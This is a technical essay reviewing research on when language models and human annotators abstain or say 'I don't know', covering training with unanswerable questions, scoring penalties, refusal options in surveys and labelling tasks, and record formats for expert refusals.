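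The second problem is unanswerable for every model, and a careful reader can label it that way. But whether "I don't know" is the right response to the birthday question depends on the model. Experts' refusals could identify problems that lack information, but they cannot show which birthdays a model has learned. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore had its model answer each training question 256 times, and treated a question as outside the model's knowledge if all 256 answers were wrong.

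### How often models abstain

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, drawn from 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted them into six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. Their main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. It was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, but that sample came from two models without special training in reasoning.

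Larger models abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models trained to reason step by step had recall 24% lower on average than the models they were trained from, and recall also fell on maths and science questions. Their reasoning often expressed uncertainty, but they still gave a definite final answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of open models, after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention in most scenarios, but fine-tuning sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. The researchers suggest the fine-tuning data contained too few such questions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then reduced abstention further. These results fit the idea that a lack of examples makes models abstain less, but the stages differ in much more than how often the data contain "I don't know".

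Two other studies found similar effects of reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with versions trained only to follow instructions. Reasoning training widened the gap between how well models answered and how well they abstained. The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued reasoning. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on robot instructions paired with images. Abstention ranged from 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B to 39.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT 5.4 abstained less when it was allowed to reason more.

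Some of the newest models abstain often, though not always for the right reason. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, two versions of ChatGPT 5.6 almost never abstained, Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only two of the eight models. A model that can identify the correct answer should abstain more often when that answer is missing, but one that can't has the same reason to abstain either way. The high rates could therefore reflect either a lack of knowledge or too much caution.

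### Training with unanswerable problems

Experiments that change the training data give better evidence about the cause. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. In different runs, they replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems with versions that another model, o3-mini, had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a condition. They prompted each model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct solution or for abstaining on an unsolvable problem, and 0 otherwise.

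Before training, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, abstained on 30% of a separate set of unsolvable word problems. Training on solvable problems alone reduced this to 8%, while training with 10% unsolvable problems raised it to 85%. The table shows results for all four models on altered competition problems and two sets of solvable problems. Each arrow goes from the result of training without unsolvable problems to the result of training with 10%.

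| Model | Abstains on altered problems | Correct on MATH-500 | Correct on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |

The larger drops are on AMC 2023 and amount to at most four of its 40 questions. A 1% share of unsolvable problems had little effect on any model. The smallest model abstained reliably only when the share reached 30%. At a 50% share, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

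Qwen2.5-7B also abstained on 94% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 1%, although all the training problems were mathematical. However, the study tested answerable questions only in maths and physics, so it does not show whether the model also started declining answerable factual questions.

The labels were imperfect too. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered to make them unanswerable, and about 13% were not valid unanswerable problems. If the training set was similar, the model sometimes earned a reward for abstaining on a problem it could have solved.

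#### Why the dose matters

The share of unanswerable questions can lead a model to always answer or always abstain. Suppose a model cannot tell which questions are unanswerable, and gets 40% of the answerable ones right. If a share *u* is unanswerable, answering everything scores 0.4 × (1 − *u*) on average under Shi and colleagues' scoring, and always abstaining scores *u*. Always abstaining therefore gives a higher score once *u* exceeds about 29%.

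*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found both extremes in a small model trained on questions about dates and periods. The model rarely abstained when 12.4% of the questions were unanswerable and always abstained when 50% were. The calculation predicts both outcomes, although the paper's scoring differed somewhat.

A model avoids this problem by learning to recognise unanswerable questions. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained models on questions, about 60% of them unanswerable, with a reward that discouraged further reasoning once the model had settled whether information was missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, and the models could still answer answerable questions.

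#### Removing the unanswerable questions again

Liang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the opposite direction. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to abstain and explain what information was missing, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning with about 30% unanswerable questions. They also trained one version without unanswerable questions and another with no penalty for abstaining on answerable ones.

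| Version | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | Answerable, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Full training | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Full training, no penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |

The original model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Training without unanswerable questions almost eliminated abstention on both. Training on the full data, which included unanswerable questions, raised abstention mainly on those questions.

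The original model also improved without training. When Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in its prompt, one of them unanswerable, its abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 59.2%. On answerable questions, the rate rose only from 18.8% to 23.2%. The unanswerable example may also have taught the model the expected format, but such a large change suggests that the model could already recognise many unanswerable questions and rarely abstained when it did.

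### Deleting examples and rewriting them

An "I don't know" can disappear from training data when developers delete the example or replace its response with an answer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these changes in four open models with between one and seven billion parameters. It used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more, to find the fine-tuning examples that seemed to most encourage or discourage abstention in each model. In one example that seemed to encourage abstention, the prompt asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declined to give one.

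The researchers then changed 2.5% of the fine-tuning data and retrained each model from the same starting point. Deleting the influential examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the responses worked much better. Replacing them with abstentions made the models abstain more on unanswerable questions, and replacing them with answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples.

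This suggests that a fabricated answer does more harm than a missing example. It matches the calculation for preference data, in which forcing annotators to choose did more harm than dropping their refusals. But many examples of abstention presumably remained after the deletions, so the experiment does not show what happens when a dataset contains none.

Abstention rose much more on questions with unknown answers or false premises than on subjective questions or questions with missing context. Luo and colleagues had chosen the examples for their influence on the first two kinds.

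### Are missing examples or bad grading to blame?

Kalai and colleagues blame grading, because most tests reward guessing, as training against known solutions does. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might give partial credit. Tuning models to do well on such tests will favour guessing, whatever examples the training data contain.

They also prove that adding "I don't know" to the data would not remove every error. A model that has learned only to imitate text will make some mistakes even if the text contains none. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, its error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text.

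Shi and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because adding unsolvable problems both gave the model new examples and created the only situation in which abstaining earned a reward. Wei and colleagues provide a better test because they varied the examples in supervised fine-tuning and the scoring in reinforcement learning. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average results on four sets of factual questions, answered without reference documents.

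| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, "I don't know" where all 256 attempts failed | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scored as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scored between right and wrong | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

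Fine-tuning on answers eliminated abstention, and relabelling some of the same questions "I don't know" restored it. No grader was involved, so missing examples can cause the problem by themselves. In reinforcement learning, a change in scoring restored abstention without new "I don't know" examples, so bad grading can cause the problem too. The two remedies led to similar rates of abstention, but the model trained with better scoring got many more questions right.

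Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, isolated the effect of scoring even more cleanly by changing only the penalty for a wrong answer. They trained a small model on 80,000 solvable logic puzzles and always allowed it to say "I don't know". Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5 times the reward for a correct answer, it abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, and errors fell below 2%.

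All these puzzles had solutions, so the model learned to abstain when it was likely to fail. The experiment does not show whether it would detect a missing premise. Shi and colleagues' scoring, by contrast, does not reward a model for abstaining when it recognises that a problem is solvable but too hard, because on solvable problems an abstention and a wrong answer both score 0.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in each test question. For example, a question could include the instruction to answer only if more than 90% confident, because an error loses 9 points. This instruction applies Chow's rule. Mohamadi and colleagues tried something similar on 11 leading models of the time, which typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions even when an error lost 100 points. Stating the penalty on tests may therefore help mainly by giving developers a reason to train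 models to respond to it.

Bad grading can also lead developers to leave unanswerable questions out of the training data. Liang and colleagues' model scored about ten points higher on answerable questions when they trained it without unanswerable ones, so a developer who compared the two versions on an ordinary benchmark would choose the one that almost never abstains.

### What caution costs

On answerable questions, the fully trained model abstained 19.9 percentage points more often than the one trained without unanswerable questions. Its share of correct answers was 10.3 points lower and its share of wrong answers was 9.6 points lower, so it lost about one correct answer for each error it avoided. It also did much better on unanswerable questions.

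In Mohamadi and colleagues' results on school competition maths, the model lost more correct answers for each error it avoided. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut errors from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems. Correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%, or roughly three lost for each error avoided. That is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but not if it does only twice as much.

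A penalty can also make a model abstain on everything, as happened in the puzzle experiment at a penalty of 20. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen. If the model answers with probability *p*, training changes its tendency to answer in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which approaches zero as the model stops answering. The usual penalty for moving away from the original behaviour contains the same factor, so its pull back towards that behaviour fades too. If answering everything loses points on average, losses on hard questions can also suppress answers to easy ones. Within ten training steps in one experiment, this made a small model stop answering questions it could still solve.

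A common training algorithm can also cancel the penalty that developers set for wrong answers. The algorithm samples several responses to each question and divides the differences in their rewards by the spread of those rewards. If one response answers and the rest abstain, a wrong answer has the same effect on training whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5. A penalty of 4.5 should make the model answer only when it is more than 82% confident, but once answers become rare, training pushes this threshold towards 50%.

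Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, then applying a threshold to that confidence only when the model is in use. They found that this improved coverage, accuracy and calibration together. Mohamadi and colleagues compared a similar approach with their own method, which trains the model directly to abstain, on maths problems. They found that their method did better whenever errors carried a penalty. The studies used different models and tasks, so it is unclear which approach is better in general.

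### When no program can check the answer

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew when abstaining was right because they had removed a premise or could check the answer. Neither method works for a borderline scan or a post that the policy doesn't address. Recorded expert refusals would be most valuable for such cases, but the training experiments above took their abstention examples from other models, templates or the model's own failures.

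*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) comes closer to this problem. The task was to decide whether the evidence supported a causal claim. Some claims had a flaw, such as relying on a survey that many people had not answered, and the prompt told the model to act on the analysis without asking whether it was sound. Yin trained a 14-billion-parameter model on examples and then with rewards from an automatic judge. A comparison version received the same training with the claims and responses mismatched.

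| Version | Declines flawed claims | Declines sound claims |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25% | 8.9% |
| General reasoning model | 10% | 28.5% |
| Trained on evidence judgments | 100% | 1.1% |
| Same training, mismatched pairs | 5% | 91.1% |

The original model already rejected 75% to 85% of flawed claims when the prompt asked it to evaluate them. Training mainly taught it to do so without being asked, and the examples alone were enough to reach 100%. The mismatched version rejected nearly all sound claims, so examples of declining help only when they are paired with the right cases. Similarly, a count of excluded cases would not replace a record of which cases the experts refused.

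The results come from only 40 flawed claims per version and one family of models. All but five of the 281 sound claims were of the same kind as the training data. The flaws were standard ones that a statistics textbook would cover, whereas experts may disagree about whether a faint shadow on a scan is enough for a diagnosis.

The biggest weakness is that no human expert rated the responses. Other language models rated them in two sessions, and Yin did not record which models. The two sessions agreed on every response to the flawed claims, but models can make the same mistakes. The automatic judge used in training was clearly unreliable, since it marked 56% of the mismatched version's responses as correct, compared with 5% in the rating sessions. A set of claims that experts had declined to endorse would have provided an independent check on both the raters and the judge.

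## Does offering a "cannot tell" option produce a usable signal?

Developers who want records of expert refusals have to give experts a way to refuse. Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether offering a "don't know" option helps. Some think it lets people admit that they have no answer, while others think it gives them an excuse not to look for one. If the second view is right, recorded refusals would mostly come from annotators who were tired or in a hurry, and a model trained on them would learn to abstain on the wrong cases.

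### Saving effort or admitting ignorance

Survey researchers call it "satisficing" when respondents take shortcuts instead of working out the best answer. Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. The "no opinion" option appealed most to the least educated respondents. It reduced the number of usable answers without improving the rest, and many survey organisations now leave it out.

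The finding about education fits either explanation, since less educated respondents may make less effort or know less about the question. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, looked for effects that would separate the two. They asked 4,810 American adults online whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and gave a random half of them a "don't know" option. Everyone could skip a question.

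Respondents who were offered a "don't know" option gave no opinion 15% of the time. Those without it skipped 10 questions out of 19,240, or 0.05%. One respondent who had said "don't know" about the estate tax later got the same question without that option, and told the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid". A developer who relies on annotators leaving questions blank may therefore collect almost no refusals.

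People who chose "don't know" seem to have had weak opinions. On the estate tax, 38.5% chose it. Those who still answered had an average confidence of 3.39 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.0 in the group without the option. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, we can estimate that those who chose "don't know" would have averaged about 2.4 without the option, between "not very sure" and "fairly sure".

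Their answers affected the results only on some issues. Without the option, the least informed respondents split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax. With the option, only 39% of those who answered wanted to keep the tax, which suggests that some respondents were guessing when they didn't have the option. On three other issues, the least informed showed no such shift. On most issues, the option hardly changed the balance of opinion among well-informed respondents, as Krosnick and colleagues would expect.

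Experts are well informed about their own field, so this result may apply to them, but the option can still show which cases were doubtful even if it leaves the overall shares unchanged. This matters because labels are used to learn patterns that predict the answers to new cases, as Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out in *Position*, whereas a survey estimates what share of a population holds a view.

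### Evidence from labelling tasks

Eckman and colleagues doubt that a "cannot tell" option encourages shortcuts in labelling, and cite two studies. In one, half the annotators had a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the distribution of labels stayed the same. With so few refusals, the distribution could hardly have changed, so the study mainly shows that annotators did not abuse the option. In the other, annotators marked relations between terms in text and could flag an item as uncertain. They used the flag more often in genres where a model also performed poorly. Eckman and colleagues call these results preliminary.

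Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, cite that work in support of their own "unsure" option. They had 480 annotators look at images of handwritten digits and similar synthetic images, and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. On average, 14% of annotators were unsure at least once about a handwritten image, and 42% about a synthetic one designed to be ambiguous.

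The researchers turned these answers into soft labels by counting "unsure" as half a "yes". For example, an annotator who says "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 gives 4 a probability of two-thirds and 9 a probability of one-third. Models trained on these labels were less confident about handwritten images that more annotators had been unsure about, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.71. This is partly a result of the training method, because the labels for those images already included the annotators' uncertainty.

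Models trained only on each image's most popular digit provide more convincing evidence. Those labels contain no record of doubt, yet the correlations were still between −0.34 and −0.47. Annotators therefore tended to answer "unsure" on images that were also hard for a model, which we would not expect if they had used the option at random.

The experiment does not settle the dispute about effort, because every annotator had the "unsure" option. Annotators also had little to gain from choosing it, since they had to answer for all ten digits either way. For the models, counting "unsure" as a full "yes" worked about as well as counting it as half. Most of the benefit over majority labels may therefore have come from letting annotators name more than one plausible digit.

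#### Refusals by paid workers

In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected refusals in a more ordinary labelling job. The Florida State University team hired freelancers through Upwork to sort 3,000 texts per task. Workers who were unsure and did not want to label a text entered 0. The consumer complaints that Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan used to test their method for choosing queries came from this dataset.

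| Task | Workers | Average accuracy | Average refusal rate | Standard deviation of refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, four topics | 10 | 74.1% | 3.4% | 4.3 points |
| Consumer complaints, six products | 10 | 78.6% | 7.9% | 7.2 points |
| Film plots, four genres | 9 | 56.5% | 3.0% | 4.0 points |

Workers refused least on the task where they made the most mistakes. They mislabelled at least 40% of the film plots by the benchmark's standard, but declined to label only 3%. Some of those mistakes may be debatable, since a plot can be both a drama and a comedy. Even so, a low refusal rate is not evidence that annotators know the answers.

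The researchers paid workers for a completed file and describe no deduction for entering 0. Workers could apparently have skipped much of the reading by refusing most of the texts, but on average they did not. Entering random labels would have saved them just as much reading, so the low refusal rates do not rule out shortcuts.

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan later checked whether workers refused difficult complaints more often. They ranked the complaints by how uncertain a classifier was about them, using predictions for complaints it had not been trained on. Workers refused to label 2.8% of the easiest tenth and 17.3% of the hardest tenth.

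The signal is real but weak for any single complaint. The average refusal rate was 7.9%, and about 22% of all refusals fell in the hardest tenth of complaints, against 10% expected by chance. With ten workers per complaint, we would expect 1.7 refusals for a typical complaint in the hardest tenth and 0.3 for one in the easiest. Refusals from several annotators are therefore much more informative than a refusal from one.

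A refusal should also get more weight when it comes from someone who rarely refuses. The most cautious worker declined about a quarter of the complaints and supplied nearly a third of all the refusals, so a simple count would largely reflect that person's habits.

The increase in refusals with difficulty could also partly reflect effort. A long complaint may confuse a classifier and also put off a worker who doesn't want to read it. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan included length in their model of refusals, but the sixfold increase is not adjusted for it. Eckman and colleagues recommend showing items in random order and recording how long people spend on each screen. If refusals come after two seconds and become more common late in a session, fatigue is the more likely cause. If many annotators refuse the same items after reading them at normal speed, the items are probably hard.

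Totakura and colleagues used none of this information in their own experiments. When an algorithm requested a label and the worker had entered 0, they discarded the text.

### When a shared default hides the doubt

People who are forced to choose do not always guess at random. In *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) had eight astronomers sort 1,256 images of galaxies that emit strong radio waves. The options were FRI, whose emission usually fades with distance from the centre, FRII, which usually has bright spots at its outer ends, and a hybrid of the two, with no "unsure" option. Including the dataset's original labels, each image had 4.7 labels on average.

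Several astronomers said they chose FRII when the image was too coarse to tell. This was sensible because only the most luminous galaxies are visible at the greatest distances, and those are usually FRII. But if five astronomers each think an image is 60% likely to be FRII and all choose it, the file shows complete agreement and hides their doubt. Random guesses would probably have split, and a soft label made from those votes would have shown some doubt.

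The votes fit this account. Images with a majority for FRII had an average entropy of 0.25, compared with 0.40 for FRI, so the class that absorbed the doubtful images looked more certain. Walls and colleagues cannot tell how many FRII labels were defaults, because nobody can check a distant galaxy's true class. They suspect the hidden doubt made their model's stated uncertainty too low. They recommend asking annotators to report their confidence and weighting the labels by it.

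The astronomers who first classified these galaxies recorded some of their doubt. They marked 404 of the 1,256 as "uncertain" and judged another 40 unclassifiable. The machine-learning dataset omits those 40.

### What different forms can record

Suppose two radiologists decline to label the same lung nodule. The first would need last year's scan to decide, and the second is a generalist who rarely sees this kind of nodule. The table shows what a file might contain under four designs.

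| Design | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Single "unsure" button | unsure | unsure |
| Choice of reasons | evidence missing | outside my expertise |
| Probability | 60% malignant | 50% malignant |
| Escalation to a senior expert with the same scan | the senior expert cannot tell either | the senior expert labels it only if the scan is clear enough |

A single "cannot tell" button is quick to use, but it mixes refusals that a model should copy with ones it should not. NVIDIA's "Needs Caution" label had this problem. Having annotators choose a reason separates the two kinds, provided they know why they refused.

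Asking for a reason can also discourage refusals. Eckman and colleagues describe survey respondents who learned to answer "no" because "yes" led to more questions. An annotator who has to fill in another screen after each "cannot tell" may likewise start guessing. Developers can avoid this by putting the reasons on the first screen as separate buttons, so a refusal takes one click, like any other answer.

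#### Probabilities and second choices

In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) collected richer answers than a yes, a no or a refusal. They asked 248 people to label 1,000 small photographs, mostly ones that earlier annotators had disagreed on. Each person gave the label they thought most likely with its probability, could add a second label with its probability, and ticked any labels they thought were definitely wrong. If someone gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers divided the remaining 10% among the labels that person had not ruled out.

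With about six annotators per photograph, models trained on these answers did almost as well as models trained on single labels from about 51 annotators, with calibration errors of 0.203 and 0.201 respectively on the larger test set. But each answer took considerably longer to collect, so total annotation time fell by less than the number of annotators did. Pavlovic and colleagues also found better calibration with about six annotators per image, using "yes", "no" and "unsure". They avoided numerical estimates because cognitive science research suggests that people are poor at giving them.

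Asking for probabilities would have shown the doubt that the astronomers' default hid. But annotators would still need a way to refuse, because a stated 50% could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that the annotator has no idea. Collins and colleagues also asked people to consider how 100 other workers might respond, so some of the numbers may be predictions of disagreement instead of personal doubt.

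#### Asking someone more senior

Escalating a refused case to a senior expert can help identify the reason for the refusal. If the senior expert confidently labels the case from the same material, the first expert probably lacked the skill or was too cautious. If the senior expert also declines, the material may be inadequate. Giving the senior expert more material, such as an old scan, then tests whether the addition makes the case possible to label.

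The senior expert also has to be able to refuse, as the senior ophthalmologist did in the Seoul eye study. Escalation can also create a lot of extra work. At the average rate in the complaints task, a single worker would send 237 of 3,000 texts to someone else.

### A payment rule for refusals

Pay can influence when annotators refuse, just as scores can influence when a language model says "I don't know", and the same formula gives the confidence threshold for answering. Suppose a correct label earns 10 cents, a refusal 8 cents and a wrong label nothing. Labelling then pays at least as much as refusing, on average, when the annotator is at least 80% sure.

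When a correct label pays 10 cents, a wrong one pays nothing and refusing pays 8 cents, an annotator who is 95% sure expects 9.5 cents from labelling and should label, while one who is 60% sure expects only 6 cents and should refuse.

However, an annotator also earns 8 cents by refusing a case without reading it. Suppose careful reading leaves the annotator 95% sure about half the cases and 60% sure about the other half. Reading every case, then answering the first half and refusing the second, earns an average of (9.5 + 8)/2 = 8.75 cents. That is only 0.75 cents per case more than refusing everything, so anyone who values the reading time at more than that will refuse everything.

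Doubling all three payments doubles the reward for reading and leaves the threshold at 80%. A cheaper version lowers each doubled payment by 16 cents, so that a correct label adds 4 cents to a fixed bonus, a refusal adds nothing and a wrong label subtracts 16 cents. The differences between the payments stay the same, so the incentives do too, at least for annotators who care only about average pay. Those who dislike losses will refuse even when they are more than 80% sure. The fixed bonus also has to be large enough to cover the deductions.

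A similar scheme can reward honest probabilities. Suppose there are two possible labels and an annotator gives one of them a probability *q*. The annotator earns 10 × (1 − (1 − *q*)²) cents if that label is correct and 10 × (1 − *q*²) cents if it is not. Average pay is highest when *q* equals the annotator's real belief. Someone who is 70% sure of a label earns 7.9 cents on average by reporting 70%, but only 7 cents by reporting 100%.

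Both schemes need some cases with known answers. For nodules, these could come from biopsies or follow-up, and should include both hard and obvious cases. Posts that a moderation policy does not address have no known answers. Paying moderators to match the majority would reward them for predicting their colleagues' votes, so a flat fee is safer for these posts. The threshold also depends on how well annotators judge their own accuracy. If someone feels 80% sure but is right only 65% of the time, they will submit labels that the rule was meant to exclude. Feedback on the known cases may help correct this.

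A stricter threshold also produces more refusals. If the pipeline then deletes them, the remaining data will contain even fewer borderline cases than before.

### A record format

To avoid this, a pipeline can store each expert's response to each case as a separate entry. The entry below is for the radiologist who needed last year's scan.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Case and material shown | nodule 412, this year's CT scan only |
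| Expert | radiologist 7, chest specialist |
| Options on the form | benign, malignant, cannot tell |
| Response | cannot tell |
| Reason | evidence missing (the other choices are damaged input, unclear rule, outside my expertise, and other) |
| Best guess, if any | 60% malignant |
| What would settle the case | last year's CT scan |
| Time spent and place in session | 95 seconds, case 41 of 60 |
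| Payment rule | flat fee |
| Passed to | radiologist 2, senior chest specialist |

Definite labels need the same kind of entry, because calculating how often an expert refuses requires knowing how many cases that expert saw. A case the expert never received should have a different code from one the expert declined, since a blank could mean either.

If the senior radiologist then compares the two scans and calls the nodule benign, that judgment goes into a new entry that lists both scans as the material shown. A biopsy or follow-up result also gets its own entry. The original "cannot tell" stays in the file, so developers can use it as an example of when to abstain if their model sees only one scan. If their model sees both, they can train it on the later label.

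## Can missing refusals be recovered afterwards?

Few existing datasets contain such detailed records. A developer whose dataset lacks refusals can try to infer them from a model's uncertainty, disagreement among the experts who answered, or blanks in the file. These signals are all related to refusal, but each can miss cases that every expert would have declined. The developer can also show experts a sample of the cases that the pipeline dropped.

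### Models that agree where people do not

If models were least confident on the cases people find hard, their confidence could stand in for the missing refusals. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested this with eight image classifiers from three families. They used CIFAR-10H, the small images with about 50 labels each, and FER+, a set of faces in which up to ten people labeled the emotion of each face. They measured human disagreement by the entropy of each image's labels.

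A single model's uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropy of all eight models raised the correlation only to 0.36 and 0.57. Among images on which at least one person had dissented, all eight models still gave the same answer for 78% in CIFAR-10H and 46% in FER+.

A confidence threshold did not remove many disputed images either. The models' average confidence exceeded 0.95 on about half of the faces. Human disagreement, measured from 0 to 1, averaged 0.156 on those faces and 0.247 on the whole set.

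The CIFAR-10H result is less worrying than it looks, because 51 people labelled each image and a single slip makes an image count as disputed. If everyone accidentally mislabelled 1% of images, about 40% of images would have at least one dissenting label. The models' confidence was also mostly justified, since they were wrong on only eight of the 5,044 disputed images on which all the models agreed. On FER+, they were wrong on 103 of 1,195 such images, or 9%. The study measured disagreement between definite labels, so its correlations do not show how well a model's uncertainty would predict refusals.

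A model can learn ambiguity from definite training labels when similar cases have conflicting labels, as the classifiers trained on Civil Comments did. Singh and Pakrashi therefore go too far in arguing that definite labels give a model no signal about ambiguity. But filters and majority votes remove many of the conflicting labels and inflate the learned probabilities. Eight models trained on the same filtered labels would all learn the same inflated probabilities, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

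Labels decided by majority vote can still carry some information about the experts' doubt. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2025), in *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty*, trained a network on images of colon polyps, using the majority diagnosis of seven pathologists but not how their votes had split. They ran the network repeatedly with random parts of it switched off. The average entropy of its probabilities was 0.63 when all seven pathologists had agreed and 0.71 when they had split four to three.

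That is a weak basis for abstention. If the model abstained whenever its 95% interval for the probability included 0.5, it would abstain on 52% of the images with a four-to-three split, but also on 36% of those with a unanimous diagnosis.

### Training on experts' disagreement

A developer who has every expert's answer can train on the disagreement directly. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* does this with two groups of models. The first group trains on the correct labels. The second starts as a copy of the first and trains further on soft labels, which are usually the average of the experts' answers. For a yes-or-no question, the method calculates

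uncertainty = variance of *p* across the first group + average of *q*(1 − *q*) across the second group,

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the models give to "yes". The first term is large when the models have learned different things, which more data could correct. The second is largest when the second group expects experts to be evenly split. If every model in the first group gives a probability of 0.9 and every model in the second gives 0.5, the total is 0 + 0.25.

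The researchers scored the method by the gap between its risk-coverage curve and the curve a perfect ordering would produce. The table shows how much the experts' answers reduced that gap.

| Dataset and task | Reduction compared with the same approach without experts' answers | Reduction compared with the best other method |
|---|---|---|
| BloodyWell: reading blood-typing tests | 49% | 46% |
| LIDC-IDRI: outlining lung nodules | 7% | 7% |
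| RIGA: outlining two structures in the eye | 49% | 34% |
| PubMedQA: answering medical research questions | 9% | 9% |

The paper's summary reports gains of 9% to 50% over the second-best method, but these figures match the middle column. The range leaves out the lung nodules.

The models learned only part of the information in the experts' answers. On PubMedQA, where two people had answered each question, the method reduced the gap by 14% compared with using a single model's confidence. Using the two people's actual answers to the test questions reduced it by 43%. The training set had only 450 questions, so a larger one might narrow the difference.

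These scores measure how well uncertainty predicts the model's errors. The study did not test whether uncertainty predicts refusals. Some of the blood-typing experts declined to answer certain cases, and the researchers discarded those cases when they ranked the experts by accuracy. An expert who refuses every hard case would therefore rank above an equally skilled colleague who attempts them.

A model can also learn from disagreement without averaging it. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (Karimijafarbigloo, Khosravi et al., 2026) trains a model to draw several outlines of the same structure. The training loss rewards both similarity to the experts' outlines and variety, so the model does not produce a single compromise. But if a radiologist declines to draw an outline, the loss has nothing to compare for that radiologist,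 and the model learns only how much the others varied.

### When everyone makes the same guess

When experts all resolve their doubt in the same way, their labels agree, so disagreement can't reveal that doubt. The astronomers who labeled unclear galaxies FRII did this. A small example shows how it can affect when a model abstains.

Suppose six doctors must mark each eye photograph "disease" or "healthy". Some photographs are too blurred to judge, and 30% of the patients whose photographs are blurred have the disease. The doctors know roughly how common the disease is among these patients, so all six mark the blurred photographs "healthy", the likelier answer.

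| Photograph | What the doctors think | Recorded votes | Soft label for "disease" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, plainly healthy | all sure it is healthy | 6–0 for "healthy" | 0% |
| Too blurred to judge | none can tell | 6–0 for "healthy" | 0% |
| Sharp, with borderline signs | three sure of each answer | 3–3 | 50% |

A model trained on these soft labels learns to predict with certainty that patients with blurred photographs are healthy. With an abstention penalty of 0.2, it should abstain on these patients, because 30% of them have the disease. Instead it calls them all healthy, and it abstains on the borderline photographs, which no doctor would have refused.

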